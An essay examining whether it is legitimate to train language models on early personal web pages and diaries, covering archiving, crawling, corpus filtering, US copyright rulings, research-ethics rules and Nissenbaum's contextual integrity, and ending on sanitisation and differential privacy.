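# The early personal web as AI training data: who the pages were written for, and what is owed to their authors

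## The early personal web and how its text reached language models

The early web, from about 1994 to 2009, gave ordinary people their first cheap way to publish. Millions of them, many in their teens, put up home pages, online diaries and blogs about their lives and interests. Most wrote for a few friends or fellow hobbyists, though anyone with the address could read their pages. Some of this writing is now part of the text used to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A diary that a 15-year-old kept in 1999 may therefore have a tiny influence on the text a chatbot produces in 2026.

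People disagree about whether it is legitimate to train language models on these pages. Much of the disagreement is about the difference between who could read a page and who it was written for. A publicly accessible page was open to anyone with the address, but its author may not have written it for everyone. The size of that difference depended on where people published and how readers found their pages.

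### Where people wrote

GeoCities, a company that hosted home pages for free, started in late 1994 and by 1999 was perhaps the third most visited site on the web. Its users did not have to learn HTML, the markup language of web pages. When they signed up, they picked a themed "neighbourhood": Athens for academic discussion, Area 51 for science fiction, Heartland for families, pets and genealogy, WestHollywood for gay and transgender life, or EnchantedForest for pages by or about children. *We Could, but Should We?* (Lin, Milligan and colleagues, 2020) describes how each neighbourhood had 9,000 addresses, numbered 1000 to 9999, and how GeoCities added "suburbs" when they ran out. A child's home page might be number 3891 in the Grove suburb of EnchantedForest.

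GeoCities grew from 1,400 users in July 1995 to 100,000 in August 1996 and a million in October 1997, according to the historian Ian Milligan's *Lost in the Infinite Archive*. Yahoo bought the company in 1999 for 3.5 billion dollars and replaced the neighbourhoods with addresses that users named themselves. GeoCities had some seven million accounts over its lifetime.

The number of pages on GeoCities is less clear. Milligan puts the peak at around 38 million, while Lin and colleagues write of hundreds of millions. *Ancient GeoCities* (Kokoshko and Jäschke, 2026) gives the best recent count, based on the Internet Archive's final crawl of the site, which is 5.3 terabytes in size. The crawl holds 317 million records, including failed requests, images and other files. Without these, pages from other hosts and exact duplicates, 55.6 million pages with readable text remain. Lin and colleagues'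 figure may come from counting every file. The 55.6 million covers only surviving pages, and many others had already gone dead before the crawl. Only about one page in twenty carries a date in its text, and those dates cluster in the early 2000s, after the neighbourhoods had gone.

By then much diary-keeping had moved elsewhere. Diaryland, LiveJournal, Xanga and Blogger all appeared around 1999 and were even easier to use than GeoCities. A writer typed an entry and pressed a button, and the new post appeared at the top of the page. Blogger, which Google bought in 2003, put its users' blogs at addresses ending in blogspot.com. Perseus' *The Blogging Iceberg*, a 2003 survey, sampled 3,634 blogs on eight such services and estimated that people had created 4.12 million blogs on them. Two thirds of those had gone at least two months without a new post, and 1.09 million had no posts after their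 first day. The Sun Journal reported around 2005 that 39 million American adults read blogs and that millions of younger people kept diaries on Xanga, LiveJournal and similar sites.

Readers usually found these pages through links rather than searches, because early search engines covered little of the web and ranked it badly. Authors listed their favourite sites, and many joined a webring, a circle of sites on one theme in which each linked to the next. Visitors signed guestbooks, and GeoCities users invented awards and gave them to one another's pages. According to Milligan, other GeoCities users wrote a disproportionate share of the guestbook messages, so a page's readers were often fellow users.

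Anyone could open a page that nobody linked to, but hardly anyone would find it. This kind of protection is called obscurity, and it lasts only as long as the tools for finding pages are weak. A crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, can work through a site's structure and collect pages on any subject, including ones no ordinary visitor would have come across. A neighbourhood with addresses numbered from 1000 to 9999 is very easy to crawl in this way.

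### From a page to a model

A page's text can reach a model only if a copy still exists when someone gathers the corpus, the text used to train the model. Blogs on Blogger and LiveJournal meet that condition easily, since both services are still online. GeoCities is a harder case because Yahoo announced in April 2009 that it would close the site and took it down on 26 October. In the months between, two groups copied what they could. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library that has crawled the web since 1996, made the final crawl that Kokoshko and Jäschke later counted. Archive Team, a group of volunteer archivists, also saved a large part of the site and released it as a 650-gigabyte torrent that anyone could download (McRae, 2019, *"Under Construction" Lives*).

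The authors had no say in this. Few can have known it was happening, and GeoCities had never given them control over robots.txt, the file site owners use to ask crawlers not to visit certain pages.

The rescued copies differ in how exposed they are. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public viewer, has very little full-text search, so visitors generally need to know an old page's exact address. Other people have put GeoCities pages back on the open web as ordinary sites. Pluimers (2025), in *oocities*, notes that public search engines index one of these mirrors, oocities, but not the Internet Archive's copy. A page on a mirror like that is easier to find today than it was in 1998, and any crawler that gathers training data can reach it.

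The Japanese GeoCities stayed online almost ten years longer than the international site, so crawlers could still fetch its pages live during that time. It closed at the end of March 2019, according to Archive Team's *GeoCities Japan*.

The crawl that matters most for language models is that of Common Crawl, a small non-profit that has collected web pages since 2008 and gives its archive away. It takes in more than two billion pages roughly once a month. It obeys robots.txt, and it does not log in to anything, so a LiveJournal entry that its author had restricted to a list of friends stays out. With far more pages on the web than it can fetch, Common Crawl has to choose, and for this it uses a measure called harmonic centrality. For a site x the standard formula is

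H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x),

where the sum runs over every other site y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links one must follow to get from y to x. A site that cannot be reached from y gets nothing from y. So a site to which 500 others link directly scores at least 500, while a diary whose only incoming link is from a friend's page, which itself has no incoming links, scores 1.

That ordering favours well-connected sites and should leave many of the most private pages uncollected. This protection is uneven because Common Crawl publishes the scores for whole sites (hosts and domains), not for single pages. An unread diary on a famous host may therefore be collected because the host is well connected.

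Developers or third parties then filter the raw crawls, which are full of menus, spam and repetition, before use. Google made the best-studied example, C4 (Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot by removing gibberish and duplicate text and applying a blocklist of 402 English terms and one emoji. Such blocklists also remove some nonsexual LGBTQ writing, so the personal pages that survive are not an even sample of what people wrote. *What's in My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2024) reports that C4 contains 365 million documents and about 154 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

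Duplicates are a common problem in training corpora. The same study found that about half the documents in RedPajama, another open corpus, were duplicates. Old home pages are prone to duplication because several mirrors may hold the same page.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts each token in the corpus from those before it. The training procedure adjusts the model's weights, its internal numbers, to make the actual token more likely. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) puts the usual size of the training data at between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens. Post-training follows, using much smaller and more carefully chosen material, such as instructions with good answers or pairs of answers that people have ranked. It gives the model its conduct, tone and stated values. Personal web writing enters almost entirely during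 pretraining, and how much of its style survives post-training has to be tested by experiment.

Only part of this route is publicly documented. The rescue of GeoCities, Common Crawl's methods and the making of C4 are well documented, and for some models the last steps are public too. OpenAI reported in 2020 that most of GPT-3's training tokens came from filtered Common Crawl data; Common Crawl gives the share as more than 80%. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl's archive. A few developers, including the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI, publish their training corpora.

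The leading companies later stopped disclosing their training data in detail. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI expressly withheld how it had built the dataset. In 2025 it released open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but described their training data only as trillions of tokens with a focus on science, code and general knowledge. So for the newest closed models, the presence of early blogs in the training data is an inference. It is a fairly safe one, since the Common Crawl web archive is free, enormous and full of blogs, and OpenAI had used it before. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of the data comes from those blogs.

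### What is known about blogs in the data

The fullest public look at personal sites in a training corpus is an April 2023 analysis of C4 (The Washington Post, 2023). Two of the Post's reporters, Szu Yu Chen and Kevin Schaul, explain in Storybench's *How The Washington Post uncovered the sources that make AI chatbots sound so smart* that the team first planned to sort the thousand largest domains by hand, but found that these held only 8% of the tokens. The rest were spread over millions of small sites. The team therefore obtained the full list of 15.7 million domains from the Allen Institute, merged mobile and foreign-language versions, and sorted about 10 million of the domains using categories from Similarweb, a web analytics firm.

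More than half a million personal blogs accounted for 3.8% of the categorised tokens. The tally included blogs on WordPress, Tumblr, Blogspot and LiveJournal. One covered live-action role-playing, and in another an academic described how a partner's unemployment affected the couple's taxes.

The 3.8% is a share of the tokens from categorized sites, though Axios' *How we all became AI's brain donors* (2023) gave it as a share of all the tokens in the data. About a third of the sites had no category, mostly because they no longer existed, and those sites probably held a good deal of old personal writing. Many of the half million blogs, however, were recent or professional. The figure therefore doesn't measure the early web in particular, and it could be too high or too low as an estimate of the early web's share.

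Even if the categorised tokens made up the whole of C4, the blogs' 3.8% share would come to just under 6 billion tokens, or fewer than 12,000 for the average blog, about the length of a longish short story. Simon Willison, a programmer with a long-running and widely read blog, looked up his site in the newspaper's search tool and reported 189,767 tokens, or 0.0001% of the corpus (Willison, 2023). Although each author's share is tiny, blogs as a class are a visible part of the corpus. Elazar and colleagues found that one of the most common ten-word strings in C4, occurring some 784,000 times, begins "You can follow any responses to this entry through", which comes from a footer that blogging software printed under posts.

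C4 is old, but Common Crawl still collects blogs in bulk. In its December 2025 crawl, blogspot.com was the largest domain, with 19.4 million pages, or 0.89% of the total. Wikipedia came second with 4.3 million. The comparison somewhat favors Blogger. As davanstrien points out about a later crawl in *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets*, the count combines every blog on the service, and in December there were nearly 244,000 of them. LiveJournal had 148,677 pages. Xanga and Diaryland do not appear among the domains with 78,000 pages or more. These counts don't show when posts were written, and people have kept blogging since 2009, so the early web's share of those 19.4 million pages is unknown.

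GeoCities is the hardest case because its text could easily have reached language models, but nobody has yet publicly shown that it did. None of the corpus studies above lists a GeoCities mirror as a source, and there seems to be no published record of one in any training corpus. No mirror appears among Common Crawl's larger domains in December 2025 either, though this is weak evidence of absence because a mirror below the cut-off could still contribute tens of thousands of pages. (Neocities, which does appear, is a newer host for hand-made sites.) The list also includes 211,316 pages from archive.org, the Internet Archive's domain, but doesn't show whether any of them are copies of old home pages. Common Crawl's first crawls overlapped with the last year or so of the live GeoCities, so they could also have collected its pages directly.

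### Open to anyone, written for a few

GeoCities encouraged its members to think of their pages as addressed to everyone. A notice to members, preserved on Fanlore, described more than 200,000 individuals "sharing their thoughts and passions with the world". Anyone who read that before publishing a page had some warning that strangers might read it. But in the 1990s "the world" meant people who arrived one at a time, usually through a link from a nearby page. Even in 2006, when blogs were well known, Pew found that most bloggers saw their blogs as a personal pursuit.

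The Axios writer, who had blogged for 15 years, found that blog well represented in the C4 database and wrote, "we produced all that stuff for one another, not for AI." Nearly everything on the early web was likewise intended for human readers, because no ordinary author in 1998 was thinking about language models. But authors fail to foresee most of what later happens to their work, and we don't usually think this alone makes the later use wrong. The dispute is over whether publishing an open page gave permission for any future use or only for the kinds of reading its author could have pictured.

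## The case for learning from anything openly published

The most permissive view is that authors gave permission for later uses by publishing open pages, or that no permission was needed. Most of its defenders are civil-liberties lawyers, technology writers and authors who want to be widely read, and they have used similar reasoning to defend search engines and digital libraries. They make two separate arguments. The permission argument is that anyone may learn from a page its author left open to everyone. The inclusion argument is that models trained without amateurs' writing would represent institutions and professionals.

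### The permission argument

Someone who posts a diary online without a password lets anyone read it. Readers may learn from it and use what they learn in their own work. A program that reads pages on a person's behalf does the same thing faster. Learning also takes nothing from the author, whose diary stays as it was.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a non-profit that campaigns and litigates for digital rights, makes this case in *Search Engines, AI, And The Long Fight Over Fair Use* (2026). EFF recalls that copyright owners sued over the photocopier, the video recorder and the search engine, and says courts accepted that copying works to index and analyse them is lawful. It puts training in the same category because developers copy texts to extract statistical relationships between words, and the resulting model doesn't replace the texts. In its review of 2025, EFF argues more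 broadly that rightsholders should not be able to restrict learning "by anyone", machines included. Techdirt, a technology policy blog that often carries EFF's articles, made the same point in *AI And Copyright* (2025): "You shouldn't need a permission slip to read a webpage", with your own eyes or with software.

Perault (2026), in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI*, concludes most explicitly that anyone who can lawfully access information may read it, analyse it and build on it. Perault wrote this for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies and gains if people accept that conclusion.

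But the argument doesn't depend on those interests. Tori Noble, writing on Techdirt in June 2026, points out that journalists, security researchers, people investigating discrimination and the Internet Archive all rely on automated access to public pages. The people who rescued GeoCities didn't ask the pages' authors first either, so anyone who is glad of the rescue already accepts some bulk copying without consent.

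Asking permission is also often impossible. In June 2026, Techdirt published an article by EFF's Joe Mullin opposing a California bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works in their training data. Mullin notes that a forum user may post a story, photograph or poem without indicating who owns it. The owner of a home page signed with a nickname in 1998, on a host that closed in 2009, is even harder to trace.

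The argument also draws on a common intuition that authors don't own their influence. Suppose a novelist in 2003 reads two hundred strangers' LiveJournals to learn how teenagers talk, then writes a book whose narrator sounds a little like all of them, without copying any sentences or naming anyone. Few people would say the novelist needed the diarists' consent. If training a model is enough like the novelist's research, the developer doesn't need consent either.

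### From reading to copying

Under ordinary copyright law, publishing a page for anyone to read does not give readers the right to copy it in bulk and build on the copies. Visitors may read every word of a home page but may not republish it, because the author holds the copyright automatically. The legal case for training in the United States therefore rests on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's permission because the public benefits.

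The permission argument has two versions. The first is that authors who left their pages open agreed to whatever followed, which is a weak claim about teenagers who had never heard of a crawler. EFF argues for the second, that the public may learn from open pages whether or not the authors agree. This version is much stronger because it doesn't depend on what anyone was thinking in 1999. But it needs a reason for overriding authors who would object, beyond the fact that their pages were open.

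Training also involves more copying than reading does. In *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a lawsuit by book authors against the company that makes the chatbot Claude, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how engineers made a working copy of each book, then a cleaned copy, then a copy converted into tokens, which they copied repeatedly during training. The plaintiffs contended that the finished model also held compressed copies of the books, and Alsup assumed for the purposes of the ruling that it did. A novelist who reads two hundred LiveJournals, by contrast, forgets most of what was in them. Developers who publish their training corpus also republish the pages, since anyone can download them.

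EFF's comparison with search engines is only partly convincing, because a search engine copies pages in order to send readers to them, while a chatbot usually sends nobody to the pages it learned from. That is a loss for a professional blogger whose income depends on visitors, but it may be an advantage for a diarist who wanted only six readers. On this point, the case for allowing training is stronger for personal diaries than for commercial sites.

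Defenders of open access also worry about where restrictions would stop. In *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI*, Muffett quotes Techdirt's founder, Mike Masnick, warning that once people accept blocking AI tools, they may end up blocking the screen readers that visually impaired people use. But a screen reader reads one page to one person who came to read it. People can welcome that and still object to a company collecting fifty million pages at once, so blocking AI tools need not lead to blocking screen readers.

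The argument assumes that the author put the page where the crawler found it. Butterick, in *AI scraping & "publicly available web data"*, objects that much of the material on the public web was put there by someone other than its author, and gives pirated books as the main example. Some old home pages are in a similar position. When a crawler collects a GeoCities diary from a mirror, the mirror's operator has published that copy, perhaps years after the author was content to let the diary disappear. Public access to the mirror is little evidence of what the author would have allowed.

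### What research ethics exempts

Universities faced a version of this question long before AI companies did, and their rules mostly favour the use of public material. The Common Rule, the US regulation that protects people who take part in federally supported research, applies when researchers interact with a living person or use identifiable *private* information about one. Information counts as private if people could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording them, or if they provided it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect it not to become public. An open home page usually doesn't meet that definition, so a researcher can study it without the author's consent. The rule also explicitly exempts secondary research on publicly available identifiable information.

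Canada's Tri-Council Policy Statement, which binds institutions funded by the country's three federal research agencies, is more cautious. Article 2.2 exempts research from ethics review if it relies only on information in the public domain and the people concerned have no reasonable expectation of privacy. The guidance says people can have that expectation even on publicly accessible sites, such as internet chat rooms and self-help groups with restricted membership. It also calls for review when researchers link public sources in ways that could identify people.

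These rules support the permission argument. Their drafters wanted to protect research subjects and still thought that most open material needed no consent. But the rules only settle which projects have to go through review, and a project that skips review can still treat people badly. They generally don't cover a company that trains a commercial product with its own money. They were also written with research in mind that usually ended in a study of the material, while a developer builds a product out of it. The Canadian version also makes the exemption depend on what the people who wrote the material could reasonably expect, which is what people disagree about in the case of a LiveJournal read by nine classmates.

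### What US courts have decided

US copyright law gives judges four factors for deciding whether copying is fair: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it. Judges also ask whether a use is "transformative", meaning roughly that it serves a new purpose and doesn't just replace the original.

Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and had bought and scanned millions of printed ones. On 23 June 2025, Alsup ruled in *Bartz* that training on the books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use, and that scanning the purchased books was also fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He likened the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer", a phrase that IPWatchdog's *Judge Calls Anthropic's Training of LLMs with Authors' Works 'Quintessentially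 Transformative'* (2025) highlighted. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders, counts this comparison among the ruling's flaws in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message*.

Two days later another judge of the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025). Thirteen authors had sued over Meta's use of their books to train its Llama models. Chhabria ruled for Meta but wrote that in most cases training on protected works without permission would probably be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works. The authors lost because they had offered no evidence of this harm. Chhabria also rejected Alsup's comparison of training with teaching schoolchildren to write, because training creates a product that one person can use to generate countless competing works, and teaching children does not. In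 August 2026 EFF and Chamber of Progress (a technology trade group) urged the judge in another case to ignore speculative competitive harm of this kind (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress*).

No appeals court has ruled on fair use in either case. Anthropic settled for 1.5 billion dollars, and the court gave final approval and dismissed the case on 20 July 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that *Kadrey* continues on a different claim, that Meta uploaded parts of the books to other people while downloading them.

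The first appellate ruling on fair use in AI training came from the Third Circuit on 29 September 2026, in a case about a legal search engine. Ross Intelligence had trained it using thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters's editors write for its Westlaw service. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, wrote for the court that the use was not fair, because Ross wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used the headnotes for a very similar purpose. The court also noted that Ross's system was not generative. It found passages in existing court decisions and generated no new text.

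Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* reaches. The title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, published by the Copyright Alliance, gives the rightsholders' reading. The Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. The facts favour a narrow reading, since a chatbot trained on a diary doesn't compete with the diary for readers.

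In the largest pending case, The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft. The US government has sided with the companies, telling the judge that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. On 2 November, Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a ruling. Three days later, Williams (2026) described the general question as unsettled in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

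### Why copyright leaves the question of audience open

Even if the Supreme Court ruled that training on any lawfully accessed text is fair use, people could still reasonably disagree about the diaries, because copyright has a different purpose. Chhabria wrote that it is meant above all to preserve people's incentive to create. A 15-year-old who wrote for friends in 1999 had no income to protect and would have written the diary anyway. Chhabria doubted that AI would hurt even the market for memoirs, since people read them because of who wrote them. A private diary usually has no market, so the factor Chhabria considers most important would nearly always favour the developer, whether or not the diarist minded.

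The rulings so far are also about books. Alsup mentioned blog posts but set them aside because neither side had raised them. Chhabria noted that about two thirds of the data for Llama 1 and 2 came from Common Crawl, but the authors' claims concerned only books.

A victory for rightsholders wouldn't help most early web authors either. The Bartz settlement pays about 3,000 dollars per eligible book before fees, and eligibility depended on copyright registration and on book identifiers such as ISBNs. Very few people ever registered a home page. Chhabria observed that where fair use fails, the developer will often have to pay for a licence. Payment can make up for lost income, but it does little for someone who never wanted strangers using their diary at any price.

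The Authors Guild (2025), which represents professional writers, comes closer to the diarist's complaint when it says that unlicensed training takes away authors' right to decide who uses their work and how. But the Guild is asking for licences, and it describes harm to "professionally created works". Copyright law comes closest to recognising an author's intended audience in its treatment of unpublished writing. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), the Supreme Court held that unpublished status weighs against fair use, because authors should decide when to release their work. Authors who put a page on the open web have mostly given up that protection. The law barely addresses writing that was publicly available but meant for thirty people. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity is well suited to such cases, because it holds that information should flow according to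 the norms of the setting where people shared it.

### The inclusion argument

The permission argument, if it succeeds, shows that developers may use these pages, while the inclusion argument gives a reason why they should. A model learns what ordinary writing is like from its training data. If developers used only text that somebody had licensed or vetted, most of it would come from publishers, newspapers, universities and governments. The model would then learn much more about how ministries write about unemployment than about how unemployed people write about it.

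The court records show how strongly AI developers are drawn to edited writing. Alsup found that Anthropic valued books for their "good writing", the kind "an editor would approve of". Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to 100 million dollars on licences, and the company negotiated with major publishers, but nobody was going to negotiate with Diaryland users one at a time. EFF adds that only the largest companies can afford broad licences, so a licensing rule would limit who could develop models as well as whose writing they could use.

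Filters already leave many people out. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) compared versions of C4 built with and without its blocklist of "bad" words, and found that the blocklist had removed about 30 million of 395 million documents. They then sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, holding 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, and others dealt with science, medicine, law and politics.

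The filter was especially likely to remove documents that mentioned sexual orientations. When the researchers read samples of the removed pages, they judged 22% of those containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Such a filter would probably also remove many pages from GeoCities' WestHollywood neighbourhood.

Dialect made an even bigger difference. The blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The researchers identified dialects with a statistical model built on tweets, and it may misjudge web pages. It assigned fewer than one C4 document in a thousand to either minority dialect, so their percentages describe small groups. Still, the gap is so wide that classification errors seem unlikely to explain all of it.

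*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) looked more directly at who writes web pages. It collected 10.3 million pages on which websites describe the people or organisations behind them, extracted their interests, social roles and locations, and applied ten filters that developers use to judge quality or detect English. Some quality filters in effect selected pages by subject matter, and some language filters missed English pages from certain parts of the world. The study covers only sites with an "about" page, which many 1990s diarists never wrote. It shows that "quality" is not a neutral standard, but it doesn't measure how the filters affect pages from the early web.

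Both studies support the worry behind the inclusion argument, but they are awkward for developers who use that argument to defend themselves. Much of the exclusion they document came from developers' own choices, such as blocklists, which a company can change without using any page whose author would object. The studies show who is missing from the data, but neither involved training a model to see how the missing text changed its output.

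The Authors Alliance, a non-profit for authors who want their work to circulate widely, uses the same reasoning when it advises writers that opting out of training may make bias worse, because models would then rely on data that is easy to get. It says such data typically comes from easily accessible online content. That already includes blogs, so the advice suits someone who wrote a scholarly book better than someone with an old blogspot.com page. Personal pages add variety mainly by comparison with licensed text.

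Some writers want their work included in training data. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that writing online is a way of voting on what future models will be like, and that people who don't write give up their say. Tyler Cowen, an economist who has blogged since 2003, has described AI systems as part of the audience for new work. Both knew about language models when they said this and could decide what to publish accordingly. Their enthusiasm can't substitute for the consent of people who stopped posting in 2002.

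### Represented without being asked

The inclusion argument depends on an ambiguity in the word "represent". In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished several of its meanings. A sample represents a population descriptively if it resembles the population in the relevant ways, whether or not anyone in the population has agreed to it. A lawyer or a member of parliament represents people because those people have given them authority to act on their behalf, and must answer to them afterwards.

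Personal pages can make a corpus more representative in Pitkin's descriptive sense. A model trained on a lot of African American English will probably understand its speakers better, and they benefit whether or not any particular blogger agreed. This is a good reason to care about who is in the data. But a diarist who contributed a few thousand tokens to a corpus of trillions has no influence over how the company uses the model and no way to object when it imitates people like them badly. Developers who claim that their models "represent" ordinary people in the stronger sense of giving them a say would need some form of authorisation, which old web pages can't provide.

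The two senses also differ in who benefits and who may be harmed. A broader corpus benefits groups and the companies that sell the model, while any harm falls on the individual whose diary it was. That is not always unfair. Medical researchers sometimes use old patient records without consent, and most people accept this when the benefit is large, the risk to each patient is small and an ethics board has agreed that asking would be impracticable. The inclusion argument could justify using old diaries on similar terms. It would then depend on how small the risk to each writer is and how much the pages improve the models, and somebody other than the developer would have to weigh the two.

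## The case that a small audience limits later use

Medical researchers can use old patient records without consent partly because hospitals have settled rules about who may see a record and why. Public online diaries had unwritten rules too. Classmates who read a friend's LiveJournal in 2003 knew they could tease her about it at lunch but shouldn't print it out for her parents. Some privacy scholars and computer scientists think rules like these still limit what strangers may do with the pages, including companies that train language models. Their case draws heavily on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity.

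### Norms of a setting

Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, wanted to explain why people resent being watched in public. Older theories of privacy were developed for other problems and did not apply well to shop loyalty cards and street cameras, which mostly record what a bystander could have seen. *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998) sets out this problem, and *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) proposes contextual integrity as the answer.

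Nissenbaum (2004) argues that every setting, including public places, has two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal there, and norms of distribution govern who may pass it on. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of a medical appointment, where it is appropriate to talk about one's physical condition but not one's salary. A doctor who mentions the condition to the patient's employer breaks a norm of distribution, even if the employer could have found out some other way.

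Nissenbaum took the underlying idea from the political theorist Michael Walzer, who argued in *Spheres of Justice* that societies distribute different goods by different principles. Money may buy cars but shouldn't buy votes, and Walzer calls it tyranny when success in one sphere gives someone command of another. Nissenbaum treats information similarly, which is why her 2004 article describes public surveillance as an injustice and not only a nuisance.

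Her later work describes each flow of information more exactly. In the version that Nissenbaum (2019) gives in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, five parameters matter:

- the subject, whom the information is about
- the sender
- the recipient
- the information type
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which the sender passes the information on, such as "in confidence"

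A patient who tells a doctor about a rash in confidence is both the sender and the subject of that information. Sending the same information to the patient's employer may break a norm.

The test for a new practice has two stages. The first, which is mostly descriptive, is to identify the setting, work out its settled norms, and check whether the new practice departs from them in any of the five parameters. If the setting is new, one looks for an older setting that resembles it. For example, Nissenbaum compared search engines to public libraries and concluded that a search company shouldn't pass on what people search for, since a library wouldn't disclose what they borrow.

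A practice that departs from the norms is suspect, but it may still be acceptable. The second stage is to ask whether it serves general moral and political values, and whether it serves the purposes of the original setting better than the old practice did. Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* (2010), quoted in Diamantis's *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025), compares the two practices by how well each does at "supporting, achieving, or promoting relevant contextual values". The settled norms get the benefit of the doubt, so anyone who wants to break them has to give adequate reasons.

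### An invented diary

In an invented example, a fifteen-year-old keeps a diary on a free blogging service in 2003. She doesn't lock it, but she gives the address only to friends, and about twenty classmates read it. One evening she writes that she failed a chemistry test, that she likes a boy in the school band, and that her friend's parents are splitting up.

| Who uses the entry | Subject | Sender | Recipient | Information type | Transmission principle |
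|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A classmate | The diarist, the boy, her friend and the friend's parents | The diarist | Someone who knows her | A failed test, a crush, a friend's family trouble | For friends, to talk about among themselves |
| A search engine | The same people | The search company | Anyone who types her name | The same facts | For anyone who asks, at any time |
| A historian | The same people, unnamed | An archive, then the historian | Readers of a book | The same facts, as evidence of teenage life in 2003 | By the rules of the profession, with names removed |
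| A training run | The same people, if the model repeats the entry; otherwise nobody in particular | Whoever crawled the page or published the corpus | A developer, then perhaps the model's users | Mostly patterns of wording | No terms: one copy, for any purpose |

If a classmate showed the entry to the chemistry teacher, only the recipient would change, but all twenty readers would recognise it as a betrayal. The teacher could have opened the page without help, so norms about who should be shown a page can exist even when anyone can open it.

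The search engine also changes the recipient. In 2003 a stranger needed a link to reach the diary, but now a stranger needs only the girl's name. The historian's readers are strangers too, but the more important change is in the transmission principle, the terms on which the entry is passed on. Historians who quote the entry without names follow rules that other historians can hold them to, and their readers learn about teenagers without learning who she is.

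Training changes almost everything about how the text is passed on. The girl no longer sends it, a company she has never heard of receives it, and the copy comes with no terms. The type of information changes too, because the developer wants the text for its patterns of wording and has no interest in the chemistry test. The model's users usually receive no information about her, though a model that has memorised the passage could repeat it.

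All three later uses fail the first stage, so any difference between them must appear at the second. The diary was for keeping up friendships, and perhaps for trying out opinions on people who would still sit with her the next day. The search engine helps a classmate who has lost the address, but it also lets in parents, and later employers, whose presence would have stopped her writing. The historian does nothing for the friendships but hardly damages them either, and the general value of knowing how people lived counts in favour of the historian's use.

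Training a model does nothing for the friendships, so its justification has to come from outside that setting. One possible justification is the inclusion argument, that a model trained on diaries may interpret teenagers more accurately. But the model might also repeat what the diarist wrote, and nobody asked her permission. The theory doesn't rule out the training, but it can't justify it until someone estimates how large the benefit and the risk are.

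The result would be different for a GeoCities page that reviewed model trains and asked visitors to sign the guestbook. Its author was writing for any enthusiast who turned up, so using the page for training departs much less from the norms under which it was shared. Lin and colleagues applied the theory to GeoCities as a whole, which included both kinds of page. The theory works best when applied to one setting at a time, but a corpus such as C4 mixes pages from many settings.

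### Text made for public use

Computer scientists applied this reasoning to language models before chatbots became popular. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) begins with two technical methods for protecting people whose text is in a corpus, and argues that neither provides the protection its name implies.

Sanitisation software finds and deletes private details. It can catch a phone number written as digits, but it can't reliably recognise that "Did you hear she's getting a divorce?" is private, because its privacy depends on who is talking and who "she" is. Brown and colleagues imagine Alice telling Bob about her divorce and Bob telling Charlie. Deleting all of Alice's messages would leave Bob's message to Charlie in place.

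The other is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that any single record has little effect on the finished model. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ in one record, and S is any set of possible models, then the training method A must satisfy

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S],

where a smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter guarantee. With ε = 1, including one diary can make any outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely. The trouble is again that secrets spread. For k records the bound loosens to kε, so if all twenty classmates wrote about the friend's parents in diaries of their own, the guarantee for those diaries together would have ε = 20. Since e^20 is about 485 million, that bound rules out almost nothing. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that real leakage is usually well below what the formula allows, but the selling point of differential privacy is that it gives a guarantee.

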